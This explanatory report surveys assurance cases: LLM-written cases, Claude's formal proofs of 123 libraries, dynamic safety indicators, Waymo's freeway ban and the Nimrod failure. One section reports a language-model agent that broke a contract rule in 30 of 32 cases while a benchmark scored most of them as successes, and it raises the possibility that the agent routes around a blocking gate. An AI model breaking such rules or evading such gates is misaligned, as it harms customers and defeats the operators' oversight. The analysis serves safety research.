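Suppose an LLM drafts 100 assurance cases and omits an important hazard from ten of them, and a reviewer catches 80% of such omissions. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, the review will miss about two of the ten faulty cases. But if the reviewer has the same blind spot as the writer in five of the ten, it will miss all five and about one of the others, leaving about six faulty cases instead of two.

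Different LLMs may share blind spots because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Graydon and Lehman expect LLMs to repeat the problems in their training data. If few published assurance cases about warehouse carts mention battery fires, one model may leave them out of the hazard log and another model reviewing the log may miss the omission.

In the system for the Cyber Resilience Act, errors could also spread through the training data. When Ikhwantri and colleagues trained BERT, they used every link in the generated cases as an example of good support. If the Qwen model that wrote the cases had cited a test plan as proof that a test succeeded, BERT would have learned to accept that mistake. Testing BERT on an outside auditor's records was a good precaution because the Qwen model had not written them. The researchers called their LLM judge independent because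 it had not helped to generate the cases, but it was also a Qwen model.

None of these studies measured how often an LLM reviewer misses the same errors as an LLM writer. Researchers could measure this by having one model draft cases, asking experts to find the errors, and then giving the cases to the same model, a different model and other people to review. Until then, a developer should not count a second model's approval as independent evidence. Giving the reviewer the original documents instead of the writer's summary would at least let it detect what the writer left out.

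Human supervision can fail too. Checking a machine-written argument differs from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman note that nobody knows how well people do the checking. A busy engineer could also approve a draft too quickly because it reads fluently.

### Producing evidence: proofs about 123 libraries

Proofs are different because a proof checker can test every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's LLM, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

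The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzz test runs a small test program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any that make it fail. This finds many bugs, but it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because even a ten-byte input can take about 10²⁴ values.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that the compiled programs met these specifications for every possible input up to a size limit, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

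The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No reviewer could read all this, but reviewers don't need to read it or trust Claude as long as they trust Rocq, which rejects any step Claude gets wrong.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a memory buffer. A manufacturer that cites one of these proofs has to check that its product uses the version Claude proved correct, because an older version may still contain the bug.

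The proofs have clear limits, several of which appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026):

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that use the libraries | Parts of a library that these programs never use |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Programs that run several tasks at once |
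| A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and any way in which real hardware differs from the model |
| Ending normally, with no crash, memory error or failed built-in check | Wrong answers |

Wrong answers may matter most for safety. Suppose the cart uses a library to read messages from its scanner, and the library reports an obstacle 0.5 metres away as 5 metres away. The proof that the library never crashes is correct, but the cart keeps going. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

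A stronger specification can rule out many wrong answers. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its data format. The proof was possible because the standard already defined the correct output. For the cart, someone would have to write an equally precise description of the scanner's messages.

### Who writes the specification?

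An LLM can also write the specification, but then nobody may notice if it requires too little. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an LLM had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The LLM specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable, which is another case of vacuous truth.

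In another study they cite, an LLM translated graduate-level mathematics into the formal language Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% of the translations matched the original meaning. LLM judges do not reliably catch such errors. In a further study, they missed a quarter of the faulty program specifications that LLMs had written.

The formal model of the program can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude for a model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent, it essentially returned a textbook description from the appendix of a well-known paper. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading LLMs scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing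 the need for experts, but their examples are easy to check.

The work on the 123 libraries avoids much of this problem. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude could not make a proof easier by weakening what it had to prove. The proofs are also about the compiled program, not an LLM's description of it. Reviewers still have to trust the conversion of the tests and the model of the processor, but both are reusable, so checking them carefully benefits every proof that relies on them.

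Similar work has begun on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V in deployed systems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering everything a complete x86 program does when it runs on Linux. The team used leading LLMs guided by human experts. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

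An LLM could therefore write Sn1, the proof that the cart's control program orders a stop, and a reviewer could accept it after reading only the theorem, the model and the assumptions. But no checker would reject the sentence "The hazard log lists every credible hazard" if it were false, so if the LLM wrote that sentence, someone would have to go through the log and look for missing hazards.

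## Can an assurance case stay valid while an autonomous system operates and learns?

Even if a manufacturer checks every claim in an assurance case when a system enters service, some may be false a year later because the software has changed or the system has met conditions that nobody tested. In a dynamic assurance case, some claims are therefore re-evaluated with data collected while the system operates. Diemert points out that people then have to keep asking whether they are confident in the current version of the case.

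### Why a fixed case goes out of date

Traditional safety cases rely on the system staying stable. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power build a system to a precise specification and analyse its known ways of failing. They can then leave the case largely alone until the next design change.

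Autonomous systems and the conditions they operate in keep changing. A self-driving car meets new road layouts, unusual weather and vehicles that did not exist when its developers collected their data. The developers also keep retraining and updating the software, so test results for last month's version may not apply to this month's. If the product relies on another company's AI model, that company may change the model without notice.

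Learned components cause a different problem, because there is no complete specification to verify them against. The warehouse cart's control program has a clear specification, which is that it must order a stop whenever the scanner reports an obstacle within two metres. A specification for software that recognises pedestrians in camera pictures would have to define which patterns of pixels show a person, including a child half hidden by a parked car and someone carrying a mattress. Nobody can write that definition, so developers train the software on labelled pictures instead. They can measure how many people it misses in a set of test pictures, but the result is a good guide only to how it will perform on similar pictures.

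Pedestrian-detection software will certainly miss some people. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six image datasets that found persistent errors. Strong detectors still missed people on a later benchmark with scenes from 27 cities. A safety case therefore has to claim that misses are rare enough, in stated conditions, for the rest of the vehicle to compensate for them, since it cannot claim that the detector finds every pedestrian.

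That claim is easy to overstate. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of pictures, and the car has time to take ten pictures before it must brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be about one in ten trillion. The real chance could be far higher, because a detector that misses someone in dark clothing in one picture is likely to miss them in the next.

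### Arguing from behaviour in each situation

Lee and colleagues describe a shift towards arguing from what a system does as well as from how its engineers designed it. Such an argument can be divided by situation.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument patterns for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. These cars use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which produces driving actions from camera images and text. One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger's instruction to reverse when someone is standing behind the car. Another supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both claims are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

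Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation, so the patterns split each claim into scenarios. For SimLingo, an existing VLA driving system, the hazard analysis covers nine scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection. The researchers also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction, whereas ordinary hazard analysis considers only what could go wrong. Each branch of the argument has to end in evidence about how SimLingo behaves.

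Someone still has to choose the scenarios, although this structure removes the need to specify what a pedestrian looks like. Eight of the nine scenarios are manoeuvres and one is a place, but none is a construction site. The case also states that SimLingo runs in a simulator with a camera as its sensor, so its top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, does not extend to real roads.

### Re-running the rules every 50 milliseconds

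Wei and colleagues applied a method called ACCESS to an underwater vehicle. In step six of the method, engineers choose which parts of the assurance case should depend on live data. In step seven, software re-evaluates those parts automatically.

The vehicle's case includes a claim about its obstacle sensors. An analysis of the hardware supports it by showing that the sensors should rarely fail. Wei and colleagues added a second supporting claim, that the obstacle data stay within a specified range, and connected it to live readings:

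1. A small program copies each reading from the vehicle into a model, which is a structured file that the assurance case cites.
2. Every 50 milliseconds, the run-time part of ACME re-runs the rules attached to the case.
3. If a reading is out of range, the rule fails, and the part of the case that depends on it becomes invalid.
4. The vehicle can look up the result and move to a safe state, for example by stopping completely.

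The evaluation software never takes control of the vehicle, so a fault in that software cannot steer the vehicle into an obstacle. For the same reason, detecting an invalid claim improves safety only if engineers have programmed a response.

Fifty milliseconds is fast enough for this vehicle, which moves about five centimetres in that time at its top speed of one metre per second. But a large case may take longer than that to evaluate. In Wei and colleagues' tests, evaluating the smallest collection of models, with 109 elements, took 100 milliseconds, so engineers would probably have to limit the live part of the case to a few simple rules.

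The trial used simulated readings because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials. It therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but gives no evidence about how well the mechanism detects the faults that real sensors develop under water.

### A silent sensor passes the test

Wei and colleagues published the rule and the values that the model contains before the vehicle sends any data:

| Reading | Accepted range | Default value |
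|---|---|---|
| North–south distance to obstacle | −50 to 50 | 0 |
| East–west distance to obstacle | −50 to 50 | 0 |
| Depth of obstacle | −10 to 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle's north–south and east–west speeds | −5 to 5 | 0 |
| Obstacle's rate of climb | −5 to 5 | 0 |
| Time stamp | Not checked | −1 |

Every default value passes the checks, so if a sensor never sent a reading, the default zeros would stay in the model and the case would still report that the sensor data were fine. Read as sensor data, those zeros would mean that a motionless obstacle was at the surface, directly above the vehicle.

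A sensor that froze after an hour would pass too, because its last reading would stay in the model. The rule also checks only the first reading, so a second sensor could send nonsense without affecting the result.

A rule that rejected any reading with a time stamp more than 200 milliseconds old would catch both the silent sensor and the frozen one. It would still accept a fresh reading that put an obstacle 40 metres away when the true distance was 4 metres. Catching that error would require comparing the reading with another source, such as a second sensor.

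Wei and colleagues also suggest storing the history of the run-time model to estimate how often the sensors actually fail, then using the estimates to update the hardware analysis. But if the rule counts silent sensors as healthy, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and the error will spread from the live part of the case to the rest.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to test claims in the safety case during operation. Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. An ordinary performance figure, such as average journey time, is not an SPI because it could get worse without making any safety claim false.

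Lagging SPIs count harm or failures after the event, such as accidents or times when a human driver had to take over. Leading SPIs give earlier warning. For a pedestrian detector, a leading SPI might be the share of images it classifies with low confidence.

A simple SPI can only defeat a claim. A year without problems does not increase confidence in the claim, and a brief lapse counts the same as a complete breakdown. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes an approach intended to raise confidence slowly while all goes well and lower it at once when an indicator crosses its threshold.

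The example software detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites and runs in a simulator, where the positions of all the cones are known. The SPI compares the cones that the software missed with those present within a set distance. A picture counts as bad if the software missed at least half of those cones, and the monitor reports its results in windows of ten pictures.

### One update, step by step

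Subjective logic calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from counts of observations. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it, the formulas are:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Suppose that the first window in operation then contains eight good pictures and two bad ones:

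| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before deployment (2,334 for, 106 against) | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| SPI for the window (8 for, 2 against) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the window's counts | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Claim after the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

Adding the counts hardly changes anything, because ten pictures are few compared with 2,440 earlier observations. An ordinary statistical update would end there.

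The method then applies a penalty, which the researchers describe in words. It moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that the SPI has failed, and leaves uncertainty alone. In the simplest version of that rule, the share is the window's disbelief of 0.167, so a sixth of the 0.955 moves across. (The researchers also add some uncertainty to the starting opinion, to allow for doubts about the test data. This example leaves that out. Including it would make the claim respond faster to new evidence.)

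With these numbers, belief would take nearly 900 windows without a bad picture to recover to 0.956. If every window contained just one bad picture, belief would fall to about 0.41 after ten windows, even though 90 of the 100 pictures were good. The result is therefore useful as an alarm but not as an estimate of how often the software works. The researchers chose this deliberately because they consider a prompt response to danger more important than an exact statistical update.

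The monitor has a weakness similar to that of the underwater vehicle's range rule. It counts a picture with no cones as good, so confidence in the car's cone detection could recover while the car drives along a motorway without cones. Leaving those pictures out of the count would fix this.

The dependence on the simulator is harder to fix, because a car on a real road has no list of the cones and cannot count the ones it missed. It could compare its camera with another sensor or send pictures to people for review, but both sensors may miss the same cone, and human review takes time. The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although consecutive windows often show the same stretch of road.

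### What a good operating record can support

Millions of hours without a failure are good evidence of reliability, but it is hard to work out how reliable a system must be to produce such a record. Salako and Muhammad study this problem for a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor's mistakes are either false alarms, when it intervenes for no reason, or misses, when it allows a dangerous manoeuvre.

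In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with beliefs about how often the monitor fails and updates them with the operating record. The starting beliefs are hard to justify in detail, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

In the example, the assessors start 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one mistake in nine billion decisions. They want to be 95% confident in a slightly weaker limit. Salako and Muhammad ask whether it matters if the record shows only that the monitor failed, not how it failed.

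While there are no failures, it makes no difference. Now suppose that the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions needed to return to 95% confidence depends on the record and on what the assessors can rule out:

| What the assessors know | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the monitor failed | About 10 billion |
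| The type of failure, and that neither type can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, but not that both types have a minimum rate | No number is enough |

If a fleet of 10,000 cars ran constantly and each car made ten such decisions a second, restoring confidence would take little more than a day based on the less detailed record, and over three years based on the more detailed one.

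This is because one type of failure can be much stronger evidence of a bad system than the other. Suppose a good scanner for the warehouse cart gives a false alarm once in a million readings and misses a person once in a billion, while a bad scanner makes each mistake once in 20,000 readings. The bad scanner is about 100 times as likely as the good one to fail in either way, but 50,000 times as likely to miss a person. Recording a missed person only as a "failure" therefore understates how strongly the event points to a bad scanner.

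An assessor can use a cautious method and still be too optimistic, because the caution applies only to the information that goes into the calculation. When records lack detail, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a decision was a mistake. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how realistic the simulation is.

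The calculation also treats each decision as independent of the last. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about this, a longer record without failures at first increased confidence but eventually reduced it, because an extremely long run of successes may mean that the car has been driving in easy conditions. Their results apply only to the period between significant changes in the software or the car's surroundings.

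### Evidence that stays with one deployment

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) turns that last restriction into a record-keeping rule for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. The paper defines a deployment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, because the change may affect how the agent behaves.

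Huang proposes a ledger that lists every requirement for each deployment and gives each requirement one of three statuses. A requirement is "established" if the evidence meets an agreed standard. It is "addressed but not established" if a method exists to check it but the standard has not been met. Otherwise it is "unaddressed".

He tried this on 456 recorded conversations in which an agent handled customer service for a simulated phone company. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after it has seen a record that the customer's contract has ended. The situation arose in 32 conversations, and the agent broke the rule in 30. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checks only the outcome, not the steps the agent took.

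A gate, which is a program that blocks forbidden actions, can enforce this rule. Part of the resulting ledger looks like this:

| Requirement | Deployment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, such as identifying the customer before changing the account | Without gate | Established for the recorded conversations only |
| Never restore a line after seeing that the contract has ended | Without gate | Addressed but not established (30 violations) |
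| The same rule | With gate | Established, if every action passes through the gate |
| The other 19 rules | With gate | Addressed, but no evidence yet |
| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Both | Unaddressed, because nothing checks the company's records |

In the fourth row, adding the gate makes the agent safer in one respect, but nobody has observed what the agent does after the gate refuses an action. It might look for another way to restore the line. The assurance case therefore needs new evidence that the agent still obeys the seven rules it obeyed without the gate.

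Four checks together flagged 407 of the 456 conversations. Huang does not count the other 49 as evidence that the agent behaved well, since each check looks for only one kind of failure. For a rule that the agent never broke, he bases his estimate on the 114 tasks rather than the 456 conversations, because the four attempts at each task tend to go the same way. This gives 95% confidence that the agent would break the rule less than 2.6% of the time. Treating all the conversations as independent would lower that limit to 0.66%, which is too optimistic.

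Applied strictly to cars, this rule would discard the whole operating record at every software update. Huang would allow evidence to carry over if someone supplied an argument for it, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying it over when there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The ledger adds a separate entry for that reason, which a reviewer can challenge.

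### Waymo: fewer injuries, and a freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026 the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and reports an even larger difference for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

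Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That average may hide local differences, since the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

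On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after repeated incidents of this kind (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

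The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Suppose one mile in a thousand runs past a construction closure, and the cars cause ten times as many injuries as human drivers on those miles but 82% fewer on all others. The overall reduction would still be 81%. The injury figures also leave out any car that enters a closure without hitting anyone.

An assurance case would treat "the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do" and "the cars stay out of closed lanes" as separate claims, each with its own evidence. The 271 million miles are strong evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second. An SPI that counted entries into closed lanes, with a threshold of zero, would have defeated the second claim at the first incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. But someone would have had to write that claim and choose that indicator beforehand. The count would also have to come from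 a source other than the car, such as road authorities or the police, because a car that fails to notice a closure cannot report entering the lane.

The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). If the correction includes new software, Waymo will need fresh evidence about construction closures and an argument that the 271 million miles, all driven with earlier versions, are still relevant evidence for the new one.

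## Have the tools been shown to make assurance cheaper or more reliable?

A self-driving fleet may need new evidence after every software update, so a tool that shortens this work could save much more money than it costs. In one small experiment, ACME saved a lot of time. There is much less evidence that tools make assurance cases more reliable, or that assurance cases prevent accidents.

### The ACCESS experiment

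Wei and colleagues asked three safety engineers with about the same expertise to develop two subsystems using the ACCESS method. One was a power supply for the underwater vehicle, and the other was a navigation unit for a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. One engineer wrote everything as text documents, another used general-purpose modelling tools, and the third used ACME. These are their times in minutes:

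| Work | By hand | General modelling tools | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply, every step the engineer did | 505 | 262 | 87 |
| Power supply, steps 1 to 5 only | 505 | 185 | 83 |
| Navigation unit, every step the engineer did | 1,143 | 502 | 105 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because it covers only the five steps that all three engineers completed. Steps 6 and 7 connect the case to live data, which is impossible with a text document, so the engineer working by hand stopped after step 5. Over the first five steps, the engineer with ACME was about six times as fast as the one working by hand and a little over twice as fast as the one with general tools. Wei and colleagues published no breakdown for the navigation unit, where the engineer working by hand did fewer steps but still took almost eleven times as long as the one with ACME.

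Most of the time saved was in steps 4 and 5, which took 380 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with ACME. Steps 1 to 3 took 125 minutes by hand and 79 with ACME.

Because only one person used each method, nobody can separate the tool's effect from the person's. If the tools made no difference, three engineers who worked at different speeds would still finish in the expected order one time in six. The navigation unit adds little evidence here because the same three people developed it. The tools probably explain much of the difference in times because the gaps are so large, but the experiment cannot show how much time another engineer would save. A newcomer would also have to learn the language of ACME's rules, which Wei and colleagues expect many practitioners won't know.

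The time saved may grow with reuse. The engineer working by hand spent about five minutes on each element of the case for both subsystems. The engineer using ACME spent 47 seconds per element on the power supply and 26 on the second subsystem, partly by reusing modelling languages created for the first.

Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the cases were correct. They counted the elements in each case, which ranged from 98 to 110 for the power supply, but did not report asking an independent reviewer to look for errors. An engineer who overlooked a hazard would have finished sooner and appeared more efficient, so the experiment is evidence about the effort assurance takes but not about its reliability.

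ACME may also be slower on large products. It ran out of memory on the largest test set because it has to load most models in full before it can query them. It took 48 seconds to process 5.7 million elements, but this may understate the time needed for a real system of that size, because the test set consisted of copies of the same models, which may be easier to process. At the rate ACME managed on the largest real collection of models, that many elements would have taken more than an hour.

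### A larger case built by hand

Viger, Joyce and colleagues, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, recorded how long a more realistic case took to write and review. The case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. If a beam becomes unstable, the system has to divert it into a block of graphite before it damages the machine. Four people wrote the 506-node case in an editing tool called Socrates. The work took 91.9 workdays, including internal review.

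At eight hours a day, that is about 87 minutes per node, compared with five minutes per element for the ACCESS engineer working by hand. The comparison is rough because the collider team's total includes studying twelve technical documents and reviewing the finished argument. But it suggests that understanding a complex system can take far longer than writing and linking the claims. The ACCESS experiment does not show that ACME would reduce the time needed to understand the system.

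Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. It would be more useful to compare the results with what the same people could have found in 92 days using another method, such as a conventional hazard analysis, but Viger and colleagues left such comparisons to future work.

The researchers did measure how many of the relevant doubts the team had identified. Three senior CERN experts reviewed the 105 defeaters, or doubts, listed in the case. By the researchers' count, the team had correctly identified 102 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94%. The other six were two doubts that the team had listed but dismissed as irrelevant, three claims that the experts turned into doubts, and one new doubt. The percentage covers only doubts that somebody thought of, so a hazard that the team and the experts all overlooked would not change it.

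Ten of the doubts did not appear in detail in the public documents. The experts confirmed that these ten were relevant, which is a benefit, but the study does not show that any were new to CERN. The collider had also been running for years, and of the four people who wrote the case, three work for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

### ARCOS: a large program with few public results

The largest effort to automate this work may be Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aims to automate the evaluation of evidence so that certifiers can quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. DARPA's *ARCOS* gives two reasons to automate. Experts face so much evidence that their evaluations can be superficial, incomplete or very slow. They also interpret vague requirements differently, so the result depends on the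 evaluator.

DARPA also wants to reuse evaluations. Evaluators now re-examine a component in every system that contains it. Evaluating it once and citing the result elsewhere would spread the cost across all of those systems.

DARPA (2019) planned for the teams to test their tools in three phases, first on a single software module, then on several interacting modules, and finally on a realistic military system. DesCert and CLARISSA were two of the projects. CLARISSA includes the logic programs that Murugesan and colleagues used to look for gaps in arguments. GrammaTech (2020) received $7.6 million over four years to develop tools that generate evidence. GE Research led a $10.5 million project to collect and organise evidence, with partners including Galois, which specialises in verifying critical systems.

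In a press release about its ARCOS contract, GE Research (2022) stated that recertifying modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million, but it gave no breakdown. These figures could still serve as a baseline. To find out whether the tools helped, someone would have to certify similar changes with and without them, and count the time people spent learning the tools and checking their output.

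Results showing whether the tools make assurance cheaper or more reliable are hard to find. DARPA's program page and the contractors' announcements describe aims, budgets and methods, but not how much time the tools saved or whether evaluators who used them caught more faults. Judson, a defence journalist, reported that Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official who helps move technology into use, called the capability viable. Bishop was more interested in whether the whole Department of Defense could adopt it and whether people without PhDs could use the tools.

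The tools may also fall short of what industry needs. In *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs*, Castillo-Effen (2024) of Lockheed Martin presented a system for querying cases in the SACM format. He said engineers want continuous evaluation, which means updating a case as the software constantly changes, but cannot yet do it.

Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces a website that hosts simulators, verification tools and complete tool suites from the program, so outside researchers can try the tools on their own systems and publish the missing comparison.

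### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Cheaper assurance cases are worth having only if the cases do some good. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for their value is poor. All three work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so this criticism comes from within the field.

A review by Rinehart and colleagues identified seven common claims about assurance cases, such as that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. The review relied on published literature and on interviews about people's own experience. Such interviews can reveal what practitioners find useful, but practitioners may be wrong about what makes systems safer. Graydon later turned the claims into narrower hypotheses that researchers could test.

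Accident records are unlikely to settle the question soon. *Ethical Assurance* reports two reasons, which it takes from Sujan and Habli: safety cases are common in industries where accidents are severe but rare, and the way people develop them varies widely between industries. (*Ethical Assurance* (2021) is itself about applying assurance cases to data-driven technologies.)

Suppose one system in a hundred has a serious accident during its lifetime, and a good safety case would halve that risk. Researchers who compared 200 systems without safety cases to 200 with them would expect two accidents in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need nearly 5,000 systems in each group. The systems would also have to be similar in every other way,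 and few companies would pay to develop a product twice.

The main alternative, following detailed, prescriptive standards, has not been tested much either. Some critics think the money would be better spent on this approach. But Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record.

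Habli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing safety cases with rival methods and asking how each is supposed to improve safety. If a safety case works by making engineers notice more hazards, researchers can count those hazards without waiting for accidents. Context matters too, because a method that helps engineers at a nuclear plant may do little for a small software company.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed a fire

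A single accident can show how one safety case failed, but not whether safety cases work on average. The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that its makers had presented as complete. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the danger to design changes from the 1960s onwards. These changes allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Earlier fuel leaks had not caused concern. The aircraft were also ageing, and the air force was using them more heavily.

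The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, reports that the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the Ministry of Defence's project team and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task.

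In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledges failings in how it applied its own procedures and apologises for them.

The customer also failed. Haddon-Cave describes officials signing off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe from a fire that needed a leak and an exposed hot pipe in the same place, especially as the aircraft grew older and flew more demanding missions.

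### What better links would have caught

If the Nimrod's hazard log had been part of a SACM file, a program could have found some of these problems but not others:

| Problem | Could a program have found it? |
|---|---|
| H73 was still open | Yes, with a query for open hazards |
| The case was presented as complete with 40% of hazards open | Yes, if the customer had run the same query |
| Earlier fuel leaks had not raised the alarm | Only if someone had linked the maintenance records to the hazard |
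| The bay had no fire suppression | Only if a rule required every fire hazard to name its protection |
| Some hazards were in the wrong risk category | No, because a wrong category is still a valid entry |
| Crews and engineers had no say | Only if the case recorded its contributors and someone checked who was missing |
| People assumed that the aircraft was safe | No |

The first two rows are a strong argument for better links. With them, anyone with the file could have counted the open hazards in seconds, and the customer would not have had to rely on what BAE Systems said at a meeting.

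Even so, H73 would have been one entry in a long list, and because it was unclassified, the program probably could not have sorted it to the top by severity. Someone with the authority to stop the sign-off would have had to read the list and recognise the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. People who already believed the aircraft was safe might have treated the list as unfinished paperwork.

A stricter tool could prevent a case from being marked complete while any hazard remained open. That restriction would have blocked the Nimrod case, at least at first. But a supplier under pressure to finish could close hazards without solving them, and the tool would allow this unless another rule checked the reasons for closure. Haddon-Cave cites a similar trap described by Tim Kelly, one of the originators of GSN, in which a diagram includes the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated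 and refers readers to the hazard log, where the true position is less straightforward. A program can confirm that the log exists and is current without detecting this discrepancy.

### Do polished results make reviewers less careful?

People who rely on an automated aid may stop looking for problems it does not report, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For instance, a reviewer who sees no errors marked in the warehouse cart's diagram might forget to ask whether the hazard log is complete.

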